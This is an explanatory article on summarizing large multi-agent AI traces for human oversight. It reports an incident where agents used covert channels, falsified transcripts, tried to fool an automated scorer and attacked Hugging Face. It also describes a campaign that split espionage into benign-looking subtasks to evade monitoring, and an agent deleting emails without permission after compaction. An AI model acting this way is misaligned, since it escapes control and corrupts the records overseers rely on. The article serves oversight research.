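# Summarizing the action traces of many AI agents for human reviewers without hiding dangerous actions

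## What a multi-agent trace is and why nobody can read all of it

A multi-agent trace is a record of the messages a group of AI agents sent one another, the programs they ran, and the files they changed while working on a task. A large group produces far more text than people can read, so the people responsible for the agents rely on summaries. Most of what a summary leaves out is routine, but it is hard to cut the routine material without also omitting the few actions a person needed to see, or making them look better than they were.

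An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes text, which can include requests to run a command, search the web or change a file. Ordinary software carries out each request, known as a tool call, and returns the result to the model, which continues until it finishes the task or runs out of budget.

Agents can also start other agents. The one that divides up the work is the orchestrator, and the ones it starts are its sub-agents, which may start sub-agents of their own. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system built to demonstrate software for visualizing what agents do. In it, a main agent takes a shop owner's request, a report agent works under the main agent, and four analyst agents under the report agent cover revenue, orders, products and strategy. The agents can pull data,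 run Python code and search the web, and they have a session memory and a longer-lasting knowledge base.

An event is one recorded step in a multi-agent system, such as a message, a tool call, a tool's reply, or a file write. A trace is all the events from one run, across all the agents. A transcript is one agent's part of the trace, including, if the operator keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

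### Eleven events from an invented trace

In the extract below, a user has asked for more disk space on a company server. Agent A is the orchestrator and agent B is its sub-agent. They share the file `plan.txt`. The "parent" column gives the number of the event that each step falls under.

| Event | Time | Agent | Parent | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | A | none | Message from user: free up space on the reporting server |
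| 2 | 10:02:15 | A | 1 | Tool call: list folders by size |
| 3 | 10:02:16 | A | 2 | Tool's reply: `/tmp` 12 GB, `/archive` 410 GB |
| 4 | 10:02:31 | A | 1 | File write, `plan.txt`: "Clear /tmp and /archive" |
| 5 | 10:02:33 | A | 1 | Message that starts agent B: "Clear what plan.txt lists" |
| 6 | 10:02:40 | B | 5 | File read, `plan.txt` |
| 7 | 10:02:44 | A | 1 | File read, `/archive/README`: "Only copy of invoices, 2019–2024" |
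| 8 | 10:02:52 | A | 1 | File write, `plan.txt`: "Clear /tmp" |
| 9 | 10:02:58 | B | 5 | Tool call: delete contents of `/tmp` and `/archive` |
| 10 | 10:03:04 | B | 9 | Tool's reply: success |
| 11 | 10:03:05 | B | 5 | Message to A: "Done, cleared as listed" |

Agent A put two folders on the list and started B, which read the list at 10:02:40. A then opened the note inside the archive folder and took that folder off the list. B, still working from the older version, deleted the company's only copy of six years of invoices. Read alone, A's transcript looks careful because A caught its own mistake, and B's looks obedient. Anyone who opens `plan.txt` the next morning will find only one harmless folder listed.

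### What logging software keeps

Real traces have much the same structure. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, builds them out of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a span as one operation with a name, a start time and an end time. Each span has its own ID, a trace ID shared by every span in the trace and, unless it is the first, its parent's ID. (OpenTelemetry uses "event" more narrowly, for a timestamped note inside a span.) Events 9 and 10, B's deletion and the reply to it, would make one span inside the span for B's whole run, which is inside A's. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes a trace as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points connected by one-way arrows, with no path leading back to where it began.

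This nesting records which agent started which operation, but not how information travelled. No parent ID in the extract connects the deletion to the file write that caused it, because B picked up the instruction by reading a file. OpenTelemetry offers span links for causal relations outside the hierarchy, such as when one program puts a job in a queue and another collects it later. These links are optional, and somebody has to write the code that adds them.

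The project is drafting a shared vocabulary specifically for AI agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool, and to fields such as the agent's name and ID. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reported that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by August 21. When Holloran (2026) reviewed them on December 4 in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, they were all still labeled "Development", which means that field names can change.

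Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October, Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) described a public beta in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added OpenTelemetry export for its agents. But OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting the recording code to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, and that the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work.

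The default setting is a bigger limitation for anyone who has to judge what agents did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name, but makes the call's arguments and result opt-in. By default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs. Privacy law, storage costs and the need to control who sees user data are sensible reasons for this, and the document suggests that production systems store the content separately and put only a reference in the span. But under the default, the record of event 9 would contain only the name of a deletion tool and two timestamps, so the log would not show whether B deleted temporary files or the invoices.

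Entire records can also be missing, and no summary can restore them. Many systems save storage by sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. Holloran notes that samplers work from the fields available when an operation starts. The outcome isn't known at that point, so a sampler of this kind may discard the record of a disastrous deletion as readily as that of a trivial one. Logs also omit steps that no recording code observes. Wang gives the example of a gateway, a checkpoint through which a company routes its calls to AI models. The gateway logs those calls but misses the planning and tool use that stay inside the agent's own program.

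### How long reading would take

Where the logging is complete, investigators of AI agents have an advantage over investigators of people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes the point that AI systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and other intermediate outputs, which make their work, in the view of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), easier to audit than the same work by humans. That holds for any single step somebody chooses to look at. Looking at all of them is another matter, and a short calculation shows why:

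reading hours = transcripts × tokens per transcript × words per token ÷ words per minute ÷ 60

Language models process text in fragments called tokens. We assume 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, and a reading speed of 250 words per minute. That speed is generous, because logs are full of code, file paths and error messages, which people read more slowly than ordinary prose.

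| Size of run | Tokens per transcript | Hours to read once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, short task | 50,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 agents, short tasks | 50,000 | 25 |
| 100 agents, long tasks | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,300 transcripts, long tasks | 1,000,000 | 65,000 |

The bottom row is roughly the size of a real case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the table's assumption of a million tokens each is probably too low. Even with that assumption, reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. Skimming at 1,000 words per minute would take about nine years.

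By the same numbers, a person with a 40-hour week to spend on the 100-agent run can read 600,000 of its 75 million words, so a summary has to reduce the run to one word in 125. Much of what is cut will be boilerplate, such as pages of program output, but deciding which words are boilerplate is already part of summarizing, and someone or something has to do it.

### Why several agents are harder to follow than one

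Even a reader with enough time would find a hundred transcripts harder to understand than one transcript a hundred times as long, because the single transcript is in order. When two agents work at once, their events interleave, and the outcome can depend on the order. After event 5 in the extract, A has two events left and B has four. Without timestamps, a reader who knows only each agent's own sequence can't tell which of 15 possible orders those six events happened in. For two agents with twenty events each, there are about 138 billion possible orders. Most of the differences between them don't matter, but the reader has to find the ones that do, typically where one agent writes to a place from which another reads. Timestamps show the order when they exist, but the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had only approximate start and end times, so the team had to reconstruct the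 times of individual actions.

Agents can also overwrite shared memory, so a reader may need an earlier version to understand an action. To understand B's deletion, a reader needs `plan.txt` as it stood at 10:02:40, but A overwrote it twelve seconds later.

Delegation can hide the purpose of a task even from the agent doing it. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 ran an espionage campaign with Claude. The group had Claude break the operation into subtasks that looked benign, then gave these to other Claude sub-agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the harmful operation from its innocuous parts. Anderson concludes that a group of agents may have dangerous properties that none of its members has, so checking the members one at a time can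 miss them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, makes a similar point about signals, which may appear only in aggregate or be scattered across a system's components.

Messages between agents are also hard to interpret on their own. "Done, cleared as listed" is an ordinary message for B to send, and it is true of the list B read, but a reader who doesn't know which list that was can't tell what it means. Wijk and colleagues often found real messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. These problems all count against the most obvious way to shorten a trace, which is to summarize each transcript separately and put the summaries together. For the extract, that method would describe one agent as careful and the other as obedient.

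### Three uses of a summary

A summarizer is anything that shortens a trace, whether a simple rule, a graph algorithm or another AI model. A reviewer is the person who reads the summary and decides whether to act. A summary can be measured by its recall, the share of dangerous events that it reports, and its precision, the share of reported events that are dangerous. If a trace contains 20 dangerous events and a summary reports 50 events, 15 of them dangerous, recall is 15/20, or 75%, and precision is 15/50, or 30%. A summarizer can reach perfect recall by reporting every event, but then the reviewer has to read the whole trace.

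How much each measure matters depends on what the reviewer is trying to do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues). The report divides AI oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Trace summaries belong mainly to monitoring and investigation. The institute's companion article, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places where overseers can look for signs of trouble: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its external actions and its communication with other agents. A full trace records all of these except the activations.

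Agents' written reasoning is worth storing. The executive summary of *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) rates it as currently the most informative signal for monitoring. The summary treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting a folder during a clean-up is not obviously incriminating. The report's main finding is that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode, including reasoning and communicating in text that people can read.

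Monitoring covers two different jobs. One is to stop a run in progress. In the extract, only six seconds passed between A's correction of the list and B's deletion of the invoices, too little time for anyone to read a summary and act on it. Live monitoring therefore needs software that can hold back a risky action while a person reviews it. The summary can then be very short, because it concerns one pending step and its immediate background. Precision matters a great deal, because each false alarm leaves agents idle and makes the operator more likely to approve the next flagged action without checking it.

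Routine review takes place after runs have ended, usually without any sign that something went wrong. It is too late to prevent the deletion, but it can lead to the invoices being restored or catch a habit before it spreads to the next thousand runs. A dangerous event that the summary leaves out at this stage will most likely never be discovered, so recall is the main concern, but it is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the dangerous events. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, finds this gap in what AI companies publish. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but if employees notice only the obvious cases, the figure is little evidence of how well the monitor catches the rest. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts,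 but not how many of those flagged transcripts reach a human, and later filters can discard a transcript that an earlier one flagged.

In an investigation, by contrast, the reviewer already knows that the invoices are gone and wants to find out how. The reviewer may have weeks, and the question is narrow enough that most of the trace is clearly irrelevant. But the reviewer needs the order of events, their causes and the exact wording. A false lead wastes an afternoon, whereas a missing event, such as A's second write to `plan.txt`, would misplace the blame. For this purpose, a summary works best as an index that links every statement to the events behind it.

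## How investigators read the traces of 1,200 agents after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated without authorization through a message board improvised inside a shared store of software packages. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, and spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly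 to find out how the scorer worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed these events with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR had earlier said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026).

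The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. Nearly all the data came from July 7 to 13. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how training had produced the behavior. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the published report. It also gave the team free access to its models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. The team spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

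### Sorting the message board with text rules

The raw copy of the message board held about 20 million files and folders. Filtering for the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages left 1.2 million. The other 18.8 million did not look like deliberate communication, but when an OpenAI researcher helped the team examine them, over 90% of a random sample appeared to come from agents cheating on hacking tasks. The filter suited a study of messages, but it removed 94% of the record, most of which appeared to be evidence of another kind of misbehavior.

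Most of the 1.2 million entries were not messages either. Each entry could hold only a short line of text, so agents had cut larger files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Software grouped the pieces with matching names, put them in order and tried to decode the result. About 1.05 million entries were parts of 5,855 files, and the team could decode 4,489 of them. Joining the pieces of a file loses nothing, so this step greatly shortened the record at almost no risk. But the team opened or ran far fewer files than it decoded.

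For the remaining entries, the team used regular expressions, patterns that match text by its spelling. For example, an entry that opened with ASK or HELP counted as a question, and one that opened with HOLD or VETO counted as coordination. These rules sorted about 6% of the 1.2 million entries into five kinds of message. In more than half of these messages, agents shared information or ideas. Another 7% of the entries matched no rule. Most of these looked like stray pieces of files, but some were real messages. The team left them unsorted because looser rules would have produced more false matches, so they gave up some recall to protect precision. Counting each rebuilt file once, they ended up with over 70,000 messages and files.

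Rules like these are fast, and anyone can rerun them and get the same answer, but they don't take meaning into account. One set, meant to find reports that agents had rigged to go out automatically when the scorer read their answer, matched 351 entries. The team expects most of these to be false matches, because agents often triggered the same reports by accident. AI agents also wrote most of the rules, and Wijk and colleagues are not fully confident that the details match what they intended.

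### Twelve searches through every transcript

Deception and teamwork are hard to find in a transcript by searching for particular words, so the team used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify these behaviors. Most transcripts were too long for the model to read at once, so it read them one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) at a time. The team ran twelve sweeps over the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, each checking every window for one kind of behavior.

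In each window, the model listed the entries that best showed the behavior, if there were any. For each entry, it explained what was happening, added a label where one applied, rated the entry's importance or interest from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for the rating. The team had written the rating guide with AI help.

| Behavior searched for | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part |
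| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some attempts, no known success, and one more channel |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major targets except OpenAI itself, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Team had no time to use much of it |
| Team structures | Team had no time to use much of it |
| Helping other agents for no clear benefit | Many examples |
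| Deceiving humans | Some malicious code with innocuous descriptions |
| Evading security checks | Team had no time to use much of it, and took examples from an earlier version |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
| Disguising written reasoning | No evidence |
| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it and none did it |

The search for deleted messages found a communication channel that the search for communication channels had missed. Overlapping searches can therefore find what one search alone would miss, but they also produce more output to read. The team was already short of reading time, as three of the rows show.

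After each sweep, an analysis agent (an AI agent assigned to read other agents' transcripts and report on them) read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, including some with each label, so that low-rated entries could still reach the report. It then searched the relevant transcripts, sometimes starting a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Finally, it reported how common the behavior was and which examples were most noteworthy. Many analysis agents ran large trees of sub-agents, like the orchestrators they were investigating.

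Finally, the investigators themselves read many board messages and excerpts from many transcripts. Analysis agents had chosen most of the excerpts, OpenAI's researchers had pointed out some, and others were random. So before an event in a transcript reached a person, a model had usually picked it out of its window and rated it, and an analysis agent had chosen it from the rated list. Losses at such steps compound, so if three steps each keep 90% of the dangerous events they receive, a person sees 73% of the total.

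The number of sweeps depended on how fast OpenAI let the team use its models. The limit was 40 million tokens per minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the last. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, which is a guess based on the description "many millions", one sweep would cover 6.5 billion tokens. Twelve sweeps would then take about 33 hours at the original limit, or a little over three hours at the final one. On a two-day visit, the final limit would give the team time to ask new questions based on the first answers, rather than only one set.

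### Putting actions in order and ranking messages

The team estimated the missing times of individual actions from moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints it. They spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighboring ones. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

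These results somewhat overstate the accuracy of the estimates, because known times tend to come in clusters, and where they were sparse the estimates could be hours off. Even the median error matters for some questions. In the invented trace above, agent B read the list of folders 12 seconds before agent A corrected it, so with an error of 12 seconds, an investigator could not be sure whether B had seen the correction. But the estimates were easily accurate enough for following a project over several days.

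Knowing who read a message was as useful as knowing what it said. In the last pass, GPT-5.6 Sol reread every context window and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on. It summarized each one using the surrounding text. The team matched messages written with messages read to build a database of about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. That is more than the agents posted, partly because it includes failed attempts to post. An analysis agent then listed 56 kinds of work, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of them. Terra could not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the team merged the two categories.

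The same database gave them a measure of importance. Each time an agent read a message, the model scored from 1 to 5 how much the agent then changed what it was doing. The team squared the scores and added them up for each kind of work, hour by hour:

importance of a kind of work in one hour = sum of (score)² over all readings in that hour

A reading that scores 5 adds 25 points, the same as 25 readings that score 1. By this measure, a small share of the messages had most of the influence. The most influential message was a package of code for one of the cheating projects, posted on July 9.

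Weighting messages by importance can considerably change what a summary shows. On the afternoon of July 11, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack on Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the messages that the classifier rated very important. Both figures are fair, but a reviewer who saw only the first might underestimate how far the attack had taken over.

The squared measure, however, counts influence on other agents, not danger. An agent that does something harmful alone, or posts a method that no other agent adopts, scores close to zero. At least three agents seem to have falsified the record of a command before the agent whose method spread on the board. Other agents didn't adopt their techniques, so a ranking by influence would put them near the bottom, although a security team would want to know about them just as much.

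### What the team understood after each visit

OpenAI first gave the investigators a small selection of transcripts and added more when they asked.

| Visit | Transcripts | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Kinds of message and agents' ethical reasoning clearer, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
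| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Main projects, chief coordinator and falsified records identified |

OpenAI had assembled the early set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. When the investigators tried to trace a sample of board messages to their authors, they found that most of the activity was missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the activity. For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the period that came from either of the two models involved and mentioned the message board. The team estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the board's activity.

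The choice of rule probably shaped what the investigators could see. A search for signs of a break-in would find the attack but could miss the days of work on fooling the scorer that led to it, since many of the agents doing that work had never touched Hugging Face. Cotra recalls in *the hugging face attack surprised me* (2026) that she first assumed the agents were after the answers to their tasks. For a time the team also thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of some large project. On their last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments and run much of the cheating research.

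The team discovered the falsified records just as late. Cotra writes that they found the agents' efforts to manipulate their transcripts on the second-to-last day. In a post on X, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, says they learned of the manipulation, the main coordinator and the overall structure of the projects only on the last visit, and reached a decent understanding of many of these things only on its final day.

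By mid-August the team had more data, but they also had a much higher token limit, better tools and two earlier drafts of the report, so the extra data alone may not be what solved the problem. They had also changed what they were searching for. The sweep for deception on the August 5–6 visit looked for attempts to deceive humans, and it missed the falsified records, which agents had made to fool a piece of software. The investigators found those records in follow-up work and then designed a sweep specifically for tampering. If falsified records were as common in the early set as in the full one, about 20 of the 285 transcripts the team had had since July contained them.

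### What the investigators could not check

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues found them hard to follow and say they often failed to highlight the most important findings. Checking the pages was slow because the original messages were also hard to interpret, and the team had to rely substantially on the agents' conclusions. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". In his experience, the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He adds that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and that the agents may have had trouble getting informative work from their sub-agents.

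Some of the analysis agents' errors were basic. One missed a large amount of the data when drawing a chart for an early draft, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The team asked one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. It found some good examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

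The team discovered other problems only after it had left the building and could no longer consult the transcripts. The report describes an agent whose peers pressed it to sacrifice its own task for an experiment. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place, so the team could report only that the pressured agent appears to have decided to go through with it.

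Using GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis was a risk because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they doubt they would have caught every lie. They did find that it tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably.

In *digital pantograph*, Sloan also objects that a model reading documents to answer a set of questions returns only those answers, while a person reading them also comes away with new questions. The late discovery of the falsified records fits this criticism fairly well, since the sweep designed to find them came after the first examples had turned up. But those examples came from follow-up work on an AI sweep, so the evidence is mixed. The open-ended search suggests that a model can also raise new leads, if someone has time to discard the bad ones.

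A person has at least read the messages and reasoning that the report quotes, but most of its counts come from classifiers. For example, analysis agents tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack and recorded an interest in the scorer for 97. The investigators say they had no time to inspect those tags in detail. The general finding is believable because the agents' own messages support it, but the exact number could easily be off.

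Wijk and colleagues accept that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors and written more useful reports. But they say that nobody had enough time, and that an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible without AI. The figures support this, since three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would get through 216 hours of text, about 0.3% of the 65,000 hours estimated above. Paying people $50 an hour to read everything once would cost over $3 million, about eight times what the team spent on AI for a dozen sweeps and much other work.

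The investigators adjusted their instructions as they went, and better instructions helped somewhat. A more capable model might also help, but Greenblatt does not expect that to be enough. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, and the incident was still hard to understand. He thinks AI agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing, even with AI help. The agents in this case also reasoned and wrote to one another in language people could read, and he thinks future agents may not.

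## What a summary has to keep

A safety summary is good if the reviewer would make the same decision from it as from the full trace. Most summaries instead aim to cover the main content of the original. The two aims can conflict, as they did in the analysis agents' long reports on the Hugging Face attack.

### The same decision from less text

Suppose that d(x) is the decision a reviewer makes after reading x, T is the full trace and S is the summary. The summary passes if

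d(S) = d(T)

*Task-based evaluation of text summarization using Relevance Prediction* (Hobson, Dorr and colleagues, 2007) applied this test to ordinary documents. People judged from a 75-character summary whether a document was relevant to a topic, and later judged the full document. A summary method's score was the share of judgments that stayed the same. Previous tests had compared people's judgments with official answers from trained annotators, but readers often disagreed with those answers. When each reader's first judgment is compared with their own later one, a change suggests that the summary lacked something.

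NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* reports that, in an early American evaluation, summaries at 10 to 17% of the original length let people judge relevance almost as accurately as the full text did and cut their decision time by 40 to 50%. But a document's topic usually runs throughout the text, so almost any fair sample will reveal it. The 100-agent run in the first section also needs far heavier compression, to one word in 125.

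Nobody can read a trace of that size in full, so d(T) has to mean the decision the reviewer would make with unlimited time and attention. Testers can know that decision only for short traces or for traces where they planted the danger themselves (see "How to check a summary against the raw trace"). The reviewer may open parts of the trace before deciding, and only the final decision counts, so a summary can leave out most of the evidence if it leads the reviewer to the right events.

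How much detail a summary has to keep also depends on what the reviewer can do. "Possible leak" may be enough for someone who can only stop or approve a run, but someone who has to choose which password to cancel needs to know which one may have leaked.

Because most runs are harmless, agreement also needs to be measured separately on the runs where the full trace would make the reviewer step in. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are dangerous and a program prints "nothing to report" for all 1,000. The reviewer makes the right decision 99% of the time, but the program scores zero on the 10 dangerous runs.

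Accountants use a similar rule. Under IFRS Practice Statement 2, guidance from the International Accounting Standards Board, a fact is material if a company could plausibly affect what investors and lenders decide by leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it. Including "obscuring" is useful because a reviewer is unlikely to act on a warning on page 900. A fact that could influence a decision is material even if it would not change the decision by itself, which matters when the danger lies in a combination of facts.

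### A software release in 2,000 events

In a constructed example that later sections also use, four agents (a planner, a coder, a tester and a publisher) generate 2,000 events while preparing a software release. Three of the events involve a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software.

| Event | Agent | What happens | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Coder | Opens a credentials file | A test has to log in to a server |
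| 640 | Coder | Copies a token into the shared notes | The tester will need it too |
| 1,871 | Publisher | Uploads a diagnostic bundle containing the notes to a public address | Outside developers use diagnostics to fix bugs |

The summary reads "tests fixed, release published, diagnostics uploaded". All of that is true, but a reviewer who hadn't also read the trace would approve the run instead of cancelling the token, taking down the bundle and checking whether anyone had used the token in the meantime.

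One more sentence would have been enough: "The coder copied a token into the shared notes (640), and the publisher posted them publicly (1,871)." The summary can omit event 212 because the reviewer doesn't need to know when the coder opened the file to decide to cancel the token. Someone investigating the leak a week later would want event 212 too, so what a summary should include depends on the decision its reader has to make.

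### Why covering the main content can hide the danger

The three events make up 0.15% of the trace. A summary that left them out but covered the other 1,997 would score 99.85% for coverage. If a 400-word summary gave every event equal space, the three together would get about half a word. Adding the missing sentence could lower the coverage score, since it would take space from the tests, which account for many more events.

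Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, make the same objection to ordinary summaries of medical notes, which may include a knee injury when the doctor is assessing the risk of pancreatic cancer. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's later rating on the review site Yelp from its first ten reviews, then picked sentences from which the model would make nearly the same prediction as from all ten reviews. The mean squared difference between the two predictions was 0.0005. It was 0.34 and 0.37 for two ordinary summarizers and 0.36 for sentences picked at random, so for this decision ordinary summarizing did about as well as random selection. Of the four methods they tested on people, only theirs helped readers do better than chance at guessing which of two restaurants would end up with the higher rating.

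The method depends on a model that can already make the decision, and that model was trained on the records of more than 11,000 restaurants. Few companies have thousands of known leaks by their own agents with which to train such a model.

AI agents' summaries of their own work show the conflict more directly. When a long task fills an agent's context window, software replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. The agent still had its task, because compaction is designed to preserve the goal, the state of the work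 and the next steps. In wider tests, various compaction methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

Long records make this worse. On one set of transcripts, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long. That share fell as the history grew towards 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries grew only about threefold when the input grew from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, so an average detail in the longer text got a sixteenth of the space. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one barely changed the length.

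An agent can perform well on a task even after compaction has dropped some of its rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested five compaction methods with four leading models on long research and programming tasks, and none consistently beat the default, in which the model summarizes its own history. Compaction kept information that the agent could read again from disk, but it dropped some rules that the agent had no way to recover. According to *Governance Decay* (2026), earlier work on compaction had optimized for accuracy or speed without checking whether such rules survived.

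A separate list helps a great deal. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a program to extract the user's instructions and add them to the end of the ordinary summary, which preserved over 90% of them in all three main test settings. This suggests that summaries of agent traces should keep safety findings apart from the account of the work, so that neither takes space from the other. However, an instruction such as "don't delete anything yet" is fairly easy to recognize, while "Diagnostics uploaded" looks like any other line in the log until someone connects it with the notes.

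### Sparse, delayed, compositional and aggregate evidence

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on detecting unsafe behavior by agents, distinguishes three patterns in which evidence of danger is hard to find. The first three rows of the table use its definitions. The fourth row adds harm that is visible only in a total.

| Evidence | Where the danger lies | In the release | What the summary needs |
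|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | In three or fewer short passages of a long, harmless record | 3 events in 2,000 | Space for rare events |
| Delayed | In an early step that matters because of another at least four turns later | 1,231 events from the copying to the upload | The early step, kept before its importance is clear |
| Compositional | In a combination of steps that are each harmless alone | The notes contain a token, and the notes go public | The connection between the steps |
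| Aggregate | In a count or sum over many similar steps | Absent, but 300 small uploads could together expose a private file | The total |

The release fits the first three definitions at once. Real incidents may often do the same, but Hong and colleagues left mixed cases out of their test of the three patterns so that each group of cases would measure one difficulty.

Compositional evidence is easy to lose even when the summary reports each action. One line might report that the coder added a token to the notes. Two pages later, another might report that the publisher uploaded diagnostics. Unless the summary also mentions that the diagnostics included the notes, the reader has no reason to connect the two actions.

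Some evidence appears only across many steps, and summaries tend to lose it because the steps are so alike. A sensible summarizer merges 300 similar uploads into one line, but if that line reads "uploaded files", the reviewer can't tell how many there were. Anthropic's example, discussed in "Summaries written by AI models", is a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks normal on its own.

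### Running memory and TRACE

One way to deal with delayed evidence is to keep notes while the agent works. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, first called MAGE and later ShadowMem. Before each action, a small language model updates a short text about whatever seems important for safety. A judge, which is the same model with different instructions, then reads this text and the proposed action, but not the full history, and approves or blocks the action.

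In one test, an attacker got an agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up a contact at another company and try to email them the document. Each step was routine office work. The memory recorded that the document was confidential and then that the contact was an outsider, and the judge approved the first two steps but blocked the email. The release has much the same structure. The memory is ordinary text, so a reviewer can check it.

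The short memory also worked better than the full history. After training, 8.3% of attacks succeeded against the judge that used it, compared with 16.7% against a judge that read everything. The attack rates in that comparison are all multiples of 1/24, so the difference may be only two attacks. But compression could go too far. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long memories during training, 20.8% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 83.3% of harmless tasks, down from 94.4%.

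A running memory has to choose what to keep before the outcome is known. At event 640, it must treat a token in internal notes as worth recording, and then preserve that line through more than a thousand updates. TRACE, short for Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, waits until it has the complete transcript. It has two parts, both built from the same language model:

1. The compressor reads the whole transcript followed by 16 special tokens, whose values it learned in training. Each of the 16 can draw on any part of the transcript. The result is 16 lists of numbers, called latent tokens.
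2. The reader receives the whole transcript again, followed by the 16 latent tokens, and calculates the probability that the transcript is unsafe.

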